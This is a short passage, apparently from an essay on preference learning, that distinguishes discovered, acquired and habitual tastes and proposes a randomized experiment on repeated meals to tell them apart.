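A preference can be incomplete without being constructed. Benavoli and colleagues model a person with fixed utilities, which a program can estimate from a hundred choices if the person is allowed to keep more than one option. Kahneman's dumbfounded people may be different, because he thought they no longer had a preference once they noticed the conflict.

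### Telling a discovered taste from an acquired one

Chapman and Gneezy (2024) distinguish three ways that doing something can make people want to do more of it. People may discover a preference they already had, acquire a new one, or form a habit without their preferences necessarily changing. An assistant can't easily tell which of these has happened from a person's requests alone.

Ratings of each meal would help distinguish a fixed taste from an acquired taste or a habit. Researchers could randomly assign people to eat either five or thirty plates of the new dish. If people are discovering a fixed taste, the thirtieth plate should satisfy as many of them as the first did, and they should only become more certain whether they like it. If they are acquiring a taste, satisfaction should rise with the number of plates. If they are forming a habit, they might keep ordering the dish even after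 their ratings showed that they enjoyed something else more. Everyone would have to eat all their assigned plates, because otherwise people who disliked the first one would drop out and the average rating would rise even if nobody's taste had changed. Boredom could also lower the ratings and hide an acquired taste.

An experiment like this could settle part of the dispute between Plott and his critics, one kind of good at a time. It couldn't answer the questions that Paul and Carroll and colleagues raise, because Bob's ratings of the conspiracy theories and the child's ratings of the piano lessons would also rise.
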